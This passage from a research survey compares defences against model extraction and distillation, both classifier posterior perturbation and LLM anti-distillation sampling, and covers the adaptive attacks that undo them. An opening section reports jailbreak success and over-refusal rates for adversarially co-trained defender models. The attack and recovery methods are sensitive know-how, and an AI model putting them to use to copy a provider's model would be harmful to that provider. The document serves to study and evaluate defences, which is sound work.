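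| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful | DAN | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before co-training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 73.5% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 71.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 73.4% |
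| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 73.3% |

Training against the larger, 14-billion-weight attacker made the defender safer on every test but also more cautious. It failed to answer 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 0.8% before co-training. Its general knowledge barely changed. AdvGame blocked more attacks on WildJailbreak and DAN, but refused nearly a fifth of the harmless XSTest requests. Which defender is better depends on how much a developer minds successful attacks compared with refusals of harmless requests.

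Bullwinkel and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, training each version three times. Average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 30.4% without the separate rescaling of rewards, and to 32.1% without the attacker's early training. The spread between runs was about 15 and 17 points in these two versions, so the size of either benefit is uncertain. They did not test the method without the helpfulness reward, so the evidence that this reward prevents blanket refusal is indirect and comes from the objective and the high rate of harmless answers.

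The attacker also settled on a narrow set of tricks during training, and two attempts to restore variety failed. That narrowness may explain why almost a quarter of the DAN prompts, which use different tricks, still worked. A defender could add attacks from other sources to the training loop or reward the attacker for trying new strategies.

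## Protecting a language model's text from being used to train a copy

A defender who protects a classifier can change the probabilities without changing the label. A chatbot usually returns only text, so its defender has to change the words customers read. Those words may include the model's reasoning, which helps customers check an answer but also helps attackers train a copy. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on reasoning text from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.43%.

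### The nested problem for text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a list of probabilities. The attacker collects the text and trains a clone, which this literature calls a student, to give the observed tokens high probabilities. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\pi$ the released model, $p_\theta$ the student with weights $\theta$, and $L(\theta)$ the student's loss on the task the attacker cares about. With a ceiling on the change to the text, the defender's problem is

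$$\max_\pi\; L\big(\theta^*(\pi)\big)$$

subject to

$$\theta^*(\pi)\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

The conditions are that the student trains on the released text $y$ and that $y$ can differ only by a limited amount from what the original model would write.

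Differentiating through the student's training would take far too much computation. In the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, one training run makes three passes over about 5,000 answers with a three-billion-weight model. Sampling also blocks the gradient, because a small change in a word's probability usually doesn't change which word is sampled. Defenders therefore replace the training run with a rough estimate of how much a student would gain from each piece of text. They calculate this estimate on a proxy student, this literature's name for the surrogate attacker.

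The ceiling $\varepsilon$ covers only some of the ways answers can get worse for users. A correct answer may still be hard to follow or take three times as long to arrive.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues introduced antidistillation sampling (ADS) in 2025. It adjusts the probability of each token while the model is writing. If a student takes one small training step on token $y$, its weights move along $\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)$, and its task loss falls roughly in proportion to

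$$v(x,y)=-\big\langle\nabla L(\theta),\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x)\big\rangle .$$

The released model draws tokens with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$, where $v(x,y)$ is the token's value to the student. The trade-off weight $\lambda$ multiplies this value, so a larger $\lambda$ gives more protection.

Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values 2, 0 and −1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the probabilities become about 0.32, 0.44 and 0.24. The most instructive token is no longer the most likely, and the token that would make the student worse becomes more than twice as likely as before.

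ADS resembles GRAD², but it uses the direction in the surrogate's weights that raises the student's task loss fastest instead of an arbitrary one. ADS estimates the scores by comparing the token probabilities of two copies of the proxy whose weights differ slightly along that direction. The estimate covers only one training step from the proxy's starting weights.

Allouah and colleagues tested ADS on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open-weight reasoning model, with Llama-3.2-3B as the student. On GSM8K, the defence lowered the student's accuracy from about 57% to 34% and the released model's from 87.2% to 82.1%.

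ADS also makes users wait longer. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, measured 89.2 seconds for a batch of 64 answers with ADS and 25.8 seconds without it. The model produced 465 tokens per second instead of 829, which explains only about half of the slowdown. If those rates count generated tokens, the average answer also grew from about 330 tokens to 650. Peak memory rose from 20 to 39 gigabytes.

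Some of the extra text was useless. One ADS answer to a question about empty aeroplane seats repeats the question and the word "raid" but never solves the problem. Dao and colleagues also found answers that switched languages halfway, and others that reached the correct result through incoherent reasoning.

### DOGe's leader and follower

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe* (short for "defensive output generation"), write down the leader–follower problem explicitly:

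$$\max_\theta\; P_T(\theta)-\lambda\,P_S\big(\phi^*(\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi^*(\theta)\in\arg\min_\phi L_{\text{distil}}(\phi;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the released model's final layer, and $\phi$ for the student's weights. $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the task performance of the released model and the student, and $\lambda$ multiplies $P_S$. The problem is bi-level in general, because the student minimises an imitation loss instead of maximising $P_S$, although the paper calls it a min-max problem.

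The training procedure is much simpler than this problem. The proxy students stay fixed throughout, so no student ever trains on the altered text. The final layer learns from an ordinary training loss, which keeps the answers correct, and from a second term that rewards KL divergence between the released model's token probabilities and the proxies'. The second term applies only to the reasoning, not to the final answer. (The printed loss adds the divergence with a plus sign, so minimising it would bring the models closer together. The text and the appendix both give the opposite aim.)

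KL divergence has no upper limit, so the defender can keep improving this term by making the text stranger. The results are therefore sensitive to $\lambda$. A value of 0.00001 gave only modest protection, 0.00003 worked well, and 0.0001 reduced the accuracy of both the released model and the student almost to zero.

Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but they assume most of what they need to prove, namely that text which diverges from the proxies' predictions will also be hard for unseen students to learn from.

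In the main experiment, on the same 7B model, users gained 1.5 points of accuracy on GSM8K and lost 2.4 on ARC, a set of science questions. Llama-3.2-1B students lost 12.9 points on GSM8K, and Gemma-3-1B students lost 22.7. The paper plots the absolute accuracies but does not give the numbers, and it defines the baseline both as a student of the undefended model and as a student before any distillation. Under the second definition, the losses would show that the text harms a student, but not how much the student would have learned from undefended text.

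Dao and colleagues reproduced DOGe with the official code and got much weaker protection than originally reported. The usable versions of the released model were 83% to 87% accurate on GSM8K. Their students scored 55% to 57%, compared with about 57.5% for students of an undefended model. In other runs, the released model's accuracy collapsed to about 31%. Dao and colleagues used students with three billion weights instead of one billion, which may explain part of the difference from the original results.

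DOGe adds no computation when the model answers a query, but it affects readability. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, rated between 19% and 31% of the reasoning traces unnatural, depending on the dataset. Li and colleagues give no rate for the undefended model. They also report sampling 30 traces per dataset, but none of the four reported percentages is possible with a sample of that size.

### Moving the proxy step into training

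Dao and colleagues' own method, CALA, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small adapter that adds a correction to its token scores. CALA addresses the same leader–follower problem, but the only inner problem they write out is a local one, which is to find the proxy weights within a small distance $\rho$ that make imitation as poor as possible. Each training round has four steps.

1. Measure how well the proxy predicts a batch of the original model's answers, then move its weights a distance of 0.001 in the direction that makes its predictions worse.
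2. Calculate how to bring the released probabilities closer to this worsened proxy's, over its 50 likeliest tokens. Positions where the proxy is less certain count more.
3. Calculate how to keep the released probabilities close to the original model's final prediction, and to a prediction from one of its middle layers, which helps keep the text fluent.
4. Update the adapter with a combination of the two gradients and discard the worsened proxy.

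If $g_u$ is the gradient that protects users and $g_a$ the one that hinders students, the combination is

$$g_u+\lambda g_a,\qquad \lambda=\max\Big(0,\;\kappa-\frac{\langle g_u,g_a\rangle}{\|g_a\|^2}\Big),$$

with $\kappa=0.5$. In this method, the weight $\lambda$ multiplies the protection gradient and changes at every update. Suppose $g_a$ is $(1,0)$ and $g_u$ is $(-0.3,1)$, so the two conflict. Then $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the update follows $(0.5,1)$, which still makes progress on protection. If $g_u$ were $(0.6,1)$, it would already make enough progress and $\lambda$ would be zero. Dao and colleagues prove that this is the smallest correction to $g_u$ that guarantees a set rate of progress. The guarantee concerns the protection loss in step 2, not the accuracy of any student.

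The proxy in step 1 is trained to imitate worse, while a real student trains to imitate better, so the method never simulates how a student would respond. The proxy's updates are also so small that it probably stays close to its starting point. In effect, the adapter makes the released model more like a small model. DOGe does the reverse, so the two methods rest on opposite ideas about which text is hard to learn from.

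Dao and colleagues tested step 1 by leaving it out. Without it, the student's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 41.0%, with the released model about 65% accurate. But the 34.2% comes from a single run. Three other runs of the full method at the same setting averaged 39.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so chance could explain most of the gap.

The table gives averages over three runs on GSM8K for four strengths of each defence. GPT-4o mini scored fluency from 1 to 100, regardless of whether the mathematics was right.

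| Strength | CALA: released model | CALA: student | CALA: fluency | ADS: released model | ADS: student | ADS: fluency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (weakest) | 89.4% | 56.1% | 97.5 | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96.4 |
| 2 | 83.0% | 52.2% | 94.1 | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88.5 |
| 3 | 79.9% | 47.7% | 87.5 | 79.1% | 50.8% | 64.5 |
| 4 (strongest) | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79.3 | 66.3% | 40.4% | 36.6 |

Students trained on CALA's text were three to four and a half points less accurate than those trained on ADS's text at the first three strengths. CALA's text was also more fluent, but CALA drew tokens less randomly than ADS at every strength, which could explain part of the difference in fluency. A batch took 31.5 seconds with CALA, 22% longer than with no defence. In a blinded check of 50 answers from each method, 36 of CALA's and 31 of ADS's had fully valid reasoning, a difference that is not statistically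 significant.

Plain sampling gave a released accuracy of 89.4% and a student accuracy of 57.5%. At CALA's third strength, users therefore lost 9.4 points and the student lost 9.8. The student had scored 43.5% before any distillation, so the defended text taught it about four points' worth. (Allouah and colleagues' starting score of under 1% for the same student probably reflects a difference in how they prompted it or marked its answers.)

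A different student, Qwen2.5-3B, did much better. It reached 67.7% after training on text from a CALA model that was only 65.1% accurate, so the copy was more accurate than the model customers were using. Qwen2.5-3B may already have been good at mathematics, but no score from before distillation is available to check this. ADS held the same student to 54.3%.

### A student who chooses what to learn from

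Most of these tests use a passive student, which gives every answer equal weight. Allouah and colleagues model a student who concentrates on the most useful answers:

$$\min_{\pi:\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)]\le\varepsilon}\;\;\max_{q:\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi)]\le\rho}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim q(\cdot|x)}\big[v(x,y)\big].$$

The student chooses $q$, its effective training distribution, by giving some released answers more weight than others. It can't add answers that the model would never release. The budget $\rho$ limits how selective it can be, and $\rho=0$ corresponds to the passive student. The game is zero-sum because both sides use the same value $v$, which stands in for the student's full training run.

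Each side's best reply to a fixed opponent has a simple form:

$$q^*\propto\pi\,e^{\eta v},\qquad \pi^*\propto\pi_0\,e^{-\lambda v},$$

where larger budgets allow larger values of $\eta$ and $\lambda$. With the gradient-based value given earlier, the second formula is the rule that ADS approximates.

Substituting one formula into the other gives the student's effective distribution as $\pi_0\,e^{(\eta-\lambda)v}$. The defence therefore fails if $\eta=\lambda$, because the student recovers the original distribution exactly. In the three-token example, a student with $\eta=0.5$ would turn 0.32, 0.44 and 0.24 back into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A real student would recover less, because it has a limited number of answers and only an estimate of $v$.

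The formula for $\pi^*$ is the best defence only against a student that doesn't adapt. Allouah and colleagues prove that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies. Under some conditions, the released model in that pair minimises the average of $\log\sum_y\pi(y|x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}$, which heavily penalises rare but very valuable answers. An answer worth 10 that appears 1% of the time contributes the same average value as one worth 0.1 that always appears. But with $\eta=1$, and if the other answers are worth nothing, the logarithm is 5.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Neither ADS nor the paper's defence solves this full problem.

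The adaptive student in the experiments applies its best reply to one small batch at a time:

1. Calculate the gradient of its loss on a separate set of problems with known answers.
2. Score each released answer in the batch by how far training on it would reduce that loss.
3. Give each answer a weight proportional to $e^{\eta v}$ and train on the weighted batch.

It sends no extra queries and rewrites nothing, so a more determined attacker could learn more.

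### A product of two models

Allouah and colleagues' own defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE), uses a value that needs no gradients, $\log\pi_0(y|x)-\log p_{\text{proxy}}(y|x)$. This is large where the original model is much more confident than the proxy, and so may know something the proxy doesn't. The best-reply formula then becomes

$$\pi(y\,|\,x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\,|\,x)^{1-\gamma}\;p_{\text{proxy}}(y\,|\,x)^{\gamma},$$

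where the trade-off weight $\gamma$ is the proxy's share. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the proxy gives them 0.3 and 0.7, then $\gamma=0.65$ produces about 0.48 and 0.52. Applying the rule to whole answers would be intractable, so PoE applies it to each token in turn.

The table compares PoE with ADS on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. Both defences used Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy.

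| Problems | Defence | Released model | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | about 57% | 56.7% | 1.00× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.64× |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1.00× |
| MATH | ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.85× |
| MATH | PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.33× |

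Adapting restored most of the accuracy that students had lost to the defences. On GSM8K, ADS lowered the adaptive student's accuracy by about five points, the same as for users. Adapting gave no real advantage against the undefended model, so the gain comes from undoing the defence and not from the extra problems the adaptive student uses. Simple clean-up doesn't explain the gain either. In a separate test, discarding answers with unexpected scripts or long repetitions raised passive students' accuracy by 2.6 points for ADS and 5.5 for PoE, but adaptive students still scored 15.7 and 12.7 points higher than them.

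The two-point difference between PoE and ADS against adaptive students on GSM8K is too small to rank them, but PoE was much faster. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated the traces on whether a person could check each step, and gave high scores to more of PoE's than ADS's. However, the proxy has 65% of the weight on GSM8K and 75% on MATH, and anyone can download it for free. Its own accuracy would be a useful baseline for measuring how much customers still benefit from the better model.

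A defence judged by accuracy alone can look much better than it is. Ma and colleagues reported that their method, which rewrites reasoning traces, reduced a student model's GSM8K accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% and slightly improved the released model's. Allouah and colleagues examined the published data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two, which would have left customers with almost no reasoning to check.

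### When the proxy changes size

The right strength for a defence can depend on the proxy. Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3B proxy with a 1.5B model from the same family and kept the ADS strength they had chosen for the larger one, $\lambda=0.052$. The released model's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21.42%. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.027 restored it to 81.56%. At that setting, the adaptive student reached 51.70%, 11.92 points above the passive one.

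A likely reason is that the values in ADS are inner products of gradients, whose size varies between proxies, so the same $\lambda$ can have a mild effect with one proxy and a ruinous effect with another. PoE is less fragile because its $\gamma$ is a share between 0 and 1. With the smaller proxy and the same $\gamma$ of 0.65, the released model was still 78.00% accurate. The adaptive student scored 52.94% and the passive one 45.24%.

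A company that updates its proxy would therefore have to retune ADS before putting it into service.

### Changing the style instead

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, disrupt the teacher's style of reasoning without using a proxy or nested optimisation. They do this because earlier evidence suggests that students improve largely by copying that style. The teacher either thinks aloud informally, digresses into an irrelevant problem, follows a wrong path before correcting itself, or uses dense jargon.

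To create a style, the defender collects 200 pairs of ordinary and styled answers to the same problems. The average difference between the model's internal activations on the two kinds of answer gives a steering vector $v$ for each layer. When the model answers a query, the defender changes the activation $x$ at selected layers to

$$x+\alpha\,\|x\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The server picks a style separately for each request, so the attacker can't learn one pattern and filter it out.

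With Gemma-3-12B as the original model, the mixed styles lowered the GSM8K accuracy of three students by 9% to just over 11%. They lowered the accuracy of a stronger student, Qwen3-8B, by 6 to 7%. Digressions alone lowered one student's accuracy by up to 32%, and the released model was more accurate with this style than with the other three. The effects on multiple-choice questions were much smaller.

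Style changes can therefore hinder a student even if the defender doesn't calculate how the student learns. The optimised methods do work better than plain randomness. When Dao and colleagues made an undefended model's word choice much more random, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, but its student still reached 56.1%. The evidence for using gradients is weaker, because PoE uses none and did about as well as ADS against adaptive students.

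In practice, these defences differ mainly in who receives the altered text. Ngo and Chattopadhyay send it only to users flagged by a separate detector, so other customers see normal answers. But the defence had a pronounced effect only when at least 75% of the student's training answers were altered, and it made little difference at 50% or less. An attacker who spread queries over many accounts and kept half of them unflagged would therefore lose almost nothing. ADS, DOGe, CALA and PoE need no detector, but every customer receives the altered text.

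Attackers can also clean the text before training on it. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that a paraphrasing tool left their defence largely intact, but that Qwen2.5-14B made the answers easy to learn from again when told only to remove irrelevant passages and reword the rest plainly. Dao and colleagues tried a simpler filter on CALA, discarding the 20% of answers that the student's base model predicted least well. When the released model was about 79% accurate, filtering raised the student's accuracy from 47.3% to 51.8%, slightly above the 50.0% it reached with ADS after the same filtering. They have not tested paraphrasing, so it is unknown whether CALA's optimised changes would survive rewriting better than a change of style would.

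## Testing the defence against attackers who adapt

The defenders' simulations did not include the filtering and reweighting that helped students learn from defended text. The surrogate attackers in EMMA and MISLEADER train on every answer as it arrives, whereas a real attacker can see the altered answers before deciding how to process them. A defence tuned against such a surrogate may stop protecting the model once an attacker adds a processing step.

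An attacker who knows or guesses the defence has several options:

- Estimate the original answers from the altered ones and train on the estimates.
- Keep only the top label of each answer.
- Filter out suspicious answers, or rewrite them.
- Buy more queries, to average out noise or replace discarded answers.

### Disguised or destroyed

An attacker can recover the original answers by learning the rule that changes them, as long as each released answer can come from only one original. If two different originals can lead to the same released answer, the attacker can't tell from that answer alone which one produced it.

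EMMA's matrix is usually fixed and invertible, so an attacker who knows it can recover the original answers. The attacker could estimate the matrix without breaking into the server, because the service returns one row of it for any photograph that the original model classifies with certainty. Ten such photographs would therefore reveal most of the matrix for CIFAR-10. With the three-class matrix used earlier, an attacker who received (0.387, 0.352, 0.261) could multiply by the inverse to recover (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). Even if the service rounded its answers to two decimal places, the attacker would recover about (0.91, 0.06, 0.03).

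The attacker could also skip the inversion and train the clone so that its output, multiplied by the matrix, matches the released answer. Wu and colleagues mention this technique, loss correction, in their review of the research on wrong labels that inspired EMMA. If loss correction worked perfectly, the clone would be as accurate as one trained on an undefended service, though this is a prediction from the defence's structure, not a measured result. A literature search found no independent re-test of EMMA or MISLEADER.

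MISLEADER has no such formula for an attacker to reverse, because the distortion is in the weights of the released models. The attacker would need outside information, such as some correctly labelled images, to find and correct the clone's errors.

If a defence adds independent random noise to each answer, an attacker can reduce the noise by repeating the query and averaging the answers. Averaging $n$ answers makes the error $\sqrt n$ times smaller, so 100 repetitions remove nine-tenths of it. *ADAGE* (2025), which protects models that analyse graphs, includes a test of this attack, in which the clones improved when the attacker repeated each query 1,000 times. For 50,000 images, that would take 50 million queries and cost $25,000 instead of $25 at Google's 2016 price. Storing and reusing the noise for each input, as MemGuard does, blocks simple repetition, but the attacker can then send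 slightly cropped or mirrored copies.

*QUEEN* (2024) describes a defence that disguises some answers and partly destroys others. Once a user's queries have covered enough of a class, the service aims to release

$$\tilde y=2s-y,$$

where $y$ is the original posterior and $s$ the average posterior of several surrogates. A clone that currently outputs $s$ would then take a training step directly away from the true answer. If $y$ is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and $s$ is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), the user receives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). An attacker who could estimate $s$, perhaps from a clone trained on earlier unaltered answers, could calculate $2s-\tilde y$ and recover $y$. The formula sometimes gives negative probabilities, and the valid posterior that replaces them loses some information for good.

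Whether a defence holds can also depend on the type of noise it adds. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports tests on Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, against an attack that infers the width of its hidden layers. One defence passed the model's scores through a nonlinear function and added noise with only a few possible values, but newly found attacks broke this defence. The same function with Gaussian noise withstood every attack in the tests.

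### A limit on every recovery method

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, put the recovery step into the defender's problem. Let $Y$ be the original posteriors for all the attacker's queries, $\tilde Y$ the released ones and $r$ the attacker's recovery method. The defender solves

$$\max_{\tilde Y}\;L\big(r(\tilde Y),\,Y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde y_i-y_i\|_1\le\varepsilon\;\text{ for every query } i,$$

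where $L$ is the mismatch between the recovered and original answers. Each released answer must also be a valid posterior with the same top class as the original. The problem contains no simulated clone, because it assumes that the clone fits the recovered answers exactly. Tang and colleagues also prove that, if the clone has the original's architecture and the loss is smooth enough, a large mismatch in the answers forces the clone's weights away from the original's.

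The defender doesn't know $r$, so ModelGuard offers two solutions. ModelGuard-W assumes the attacker does no recovery. It shifts probability from likely classes to unlikely ones until the answer reaches the distance limit or the top class is about to change. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, the animal posterior (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), with cat barely ahead of fox.

ModelGuard-S prepares for the best possible recovery. For squared error, that is the average of all the original answers that could have produced the released one. With $N$ queries and $C$ classes, no method can beat the limit

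$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r(\tilde Y)-Y\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{NC}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y\,|\,\tilde Y)\Big),$$

where $h(Y|\tilde Y)$, the conditional entropy, measures how uncertain the original answers remain after the attacker has seen the released ones. Suppose an attacker knows only that a single number lies somewhere in an interval of width 0.2, with every value equally likely. The formula guarantees an average squared error of at least 0.0023, and the best guess, the midpoint, has an error of 0.0033. An invertible disguise leaves no uncertainty, so $h$ is minus infinity and the guaranteed error is zero.

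ModelGuard-S gives many different answers the same replacement to keep the entropy high. For each top class, the server stores an ordered list of posteriors.

1. Compute the original posterior and look up the list for its top class.
2. If no stored posterior is within $\varepsilon$, add the new one to the end of the list.
3. Return the earliest stored posterior that is within $\varepsilon$.

The order stops repeated queries from revealing more. When Tang and colleagues returned the nearest stored posterior instead, sending 50,000 images a second time changed 2,335 of the answers for Caltech-256. Averaging the two answers reduced the recovery error on those images from 0.300 to 0.193.

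The published bound needs two corrections before it applies to ModelGuard-S. First, probabilities sum to 1, so the others determine the last one, and the entropy of the full vector is minus infinity for every defence. Using only $C-1$ probabilities fixes this. Second, the bound must be restricted to later answers that reuse a stored posterior, because Step 2 releases each newly stored posterior unaltered. In one test, the list of stored posteriors grew slowly after about 4,000 queries, which limits this leak.

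The bound applies to the posteriors, not to the clone's accuracy. ModelGuard-S preserves the top class, and no defence that does so can make an adaptive attacker's clone less accurate than one trained only on labels.

### Earlier defences under recovery attacks

*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a recovery attack, which trains a network to turn perturbed answers back into clean ones. Tang and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of a clone trained on MAD's answers from 49.90% to 60.94% on the bird photographs, and from 66.20% to 80.16% on Caltech-256.

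Tang and colleagues added an attack that uses a lookup table to approximate the best possible recovery of the original posteriors. The attacker perturbs a million sample posteriors with the known defence, finds those whose perturbed versions match a released answer, and averages the unperturbed versions. They combined this and other attacks with KnockoffNets, using 50,000 queries. The table compares ordinary training on the released answers with whichever attack produced the most accurate clone.

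| Defence | Birds, ordinary training | Birds, best attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, best attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 71.28% | 71.28% | 87.32% | 87.86% |
| MAD | 49.90% | 71.16% | 83.61% | 87.20% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 52.09% | 71.61% | 82.84% | 87.13% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 63.27% | 66.33% | 86.91% | 87.37% |
| Labels only | 49.10% | 53.33% | 83.51% | 86.16% |
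| ModelGuard-W | 32.14% | 67.69% | 75.06% | 85.63% |
| ModelGuard-S | 52.97% | 55.56% | 84.11% | 85.36% |

On the bird photographs, MAD and Adaptive Misinformation lost all their protection. The best attack more than doubled the clone's accuracy against ModelGuard-W, which had looked by far the strongest defence under ordinary training. ModelGuard-S and the label-only service, which destroy information, lost only a few points of protection. On CIFAR-10, no defence helped much, because with ten classes the label alone is enough to train a good clone.

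The lookup attack is idealised because Tang and colleagues drew its samples from around the true original posteriors, which a real attacker wouldn't have, although the attack didn't know which sample belonged to which query. Against MAD on the birds, a real attacker could therefore expect a result between D-DAE's 61% and the lookup attack's 71%. Tang and colleagues used the version of MAD that never changes the top class, and they did not test GRAD² or EMMA, both of which can change it.

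A weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Against ModelGuard-W, D-DAE lowered the bird clone's accuracy to 23.11%, which could easily have been mistaken for proof that the defence resists recovery. The clone reached 58.97% when the same type of network was trained on pairs from the lookup table.

ModelGuard-S protects the model about as well as returning labels alone, but it gives customers more useful answers. Customers can use probabilities to spot images unlike anything in the training data, by checking whether the top probability is low. This check is impossible with a label-only service, which gives every answer a probability of 1. With ModelGuard-S, the check ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one at least 80% of the time for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.75. ModelGuard-S also added very little delay, whereas MAD and ModelGuard-W slowed the service considerably.

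Keeping the defence secret may not help for long. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack that infers the type of defence from the pattern of answers, then reverses it. The paper reports that this improves clone accuracy by up to 82.42%, and it reports promising results against unknown defences on Microsoft Azure and Face++. *BESA* (2025) extends the approach to encoders, which return long lists of features instead of class probabilities, and reports improvements of up to 24.63%.

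### Language-model defences across attacks

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison for text and benchmarks six attacks and ten defences. The attacks range from SeqKD, which trains a student model directly on answers to a fixed set of questions, to QEDKS, which generates follow-up questions. SODA trains the student to prefer the original model's answers to its own.

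Three of the defences (ADS, DOGe and Ma and colleagues' Trace Rewriting) are meant to make the text less useful for training. Three more hide a signal in the text that a detector should later find in the student. Another three look for suspicious queries, and one, DuFFin, compares a suspect model's answers with the original's. The benchmark measures the student's average accuracy on six tasks, how similar its answers are to the original's, and how much it repeats itself. It also uses each defence's own measure of success.

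The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B students after 1,000 queries to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Trace Rewriting was the only one of the three defences to lower accuracy under all these attacks, always by less than a point. ADS had a clear effect only on QEDKS. But Liu and colleagues tested each defence at only one strength and didn't measure how much worse it made the model for users, so some settings may have been mild.

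The students may also have learned so little that a defence had little to prevent. In a separate test with Llama models and no defence, SeqKD's student was 60.70% accurate after 100 queries, 61.10% after 1,000 and 60.54% after 10,000. Without the student's score before training, it is hard to tell how much of this accuracy came from training.

The other protections did not hold across attacks either. Two query detectors flagged every batch of QEDKS questions but at most 5% of SeqKD batches, whose questions came from an ordinary pool. The detectors raised no false alarms, but the test included only four harmless batches. DuFFin ranked extracted students above other models less often than chance. One of the models counted as unrelated, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, comes from the same family as the original model, so the comparison may have been unfair to DuFFin.

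The hidden signals were also unreliable. The Radioactivity detector gave strong evidence of copying (p ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸) for a QEDKS student model trained on marked text. But it gave almost the same p-value for a student model trained on unmarked text, so the mark can't explain the result.

Liu and colleagues also rewrote marked answers before training SeqKD students, either by paraphrasing them or by translating them into French and back. With Radioactivity, paraphrasing lowered the student's accuracy from 58.05% to 56.05%, and translation lowered it to 48.62%. The attacker can therefore lose more than they gain by rewriting. Liu and colleagues tested rewriting only against the defences with hidden signals, so the results don't show whether it would undo ADS, DOGe or Trace Rewriting.

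### A test protocol

A convincing test would freeze the released model and then meet the following conditions.

1. **Equal cost to users.** Fix the loss of accuracy and the change in the probabilities before comparing clones. Wu and colleagues fixed the first, and Tang and colleagues limited both for most of the defences they compared. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, fixed users' squared error. The comparisons for MISLEADER and the lifecycle benchmark did not equalise the cost.

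2. **A label-only baseline.** Attack the defended service using only its labels, and compare it with a service that returns nothing else. Tang and colleagues did both. The MISLEADER experiments included a label-only attack.

3. **Unseen architectures and queries.** Wu and colleagues changed the clone's architecture and the query set in separate tests. Tang and colleagues gave every clone the original's architecture, and all the clone architectures in the MISLEADER tests had also served as surrogates.

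4. **An adaptive attacker with a stated budget.** State how many queries, labelled examples and hours of computing the attacker gets, and what it knows about the defence. Try the recovery method on a simple invertible perturbation as well, because an attack that fails there is too weak to prove anything. Tang and colleagues meet most of this condition, as do Allouah and colleagues, whose adaptive students sent no extra queries.

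5. **A clone trained without the service.** Give the same starting network the attacker's own data but none of the service's answers. If it reaches 50% and the defended clone reaches 55%, the service contributed only five points. Dao and colleagues reported one student's score before distillation, which serves a similar purpose. Tang and colleagues and the lifecycle benchmark have no such baseline.

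6. **Repeated runs.** With three runs each and a standard deviation of 5.5 points, as for CALA's student at one setting, a difference of 4.5 points between two defences would be only one standard error. Mori and colleagues repeated their wine experiment 50 times, and Dao and colleagues ran their main comparison three times. ModelGuard and the lifecycle benchmark report single results.

7. **Training time and delay.** Orekondy and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, Allouah and colleagues, and Dao and colleagues all measured the delay for users. The training figure should include every surrogate and every discarded setting, since a company may have to pay it again whenever it updates the original model.
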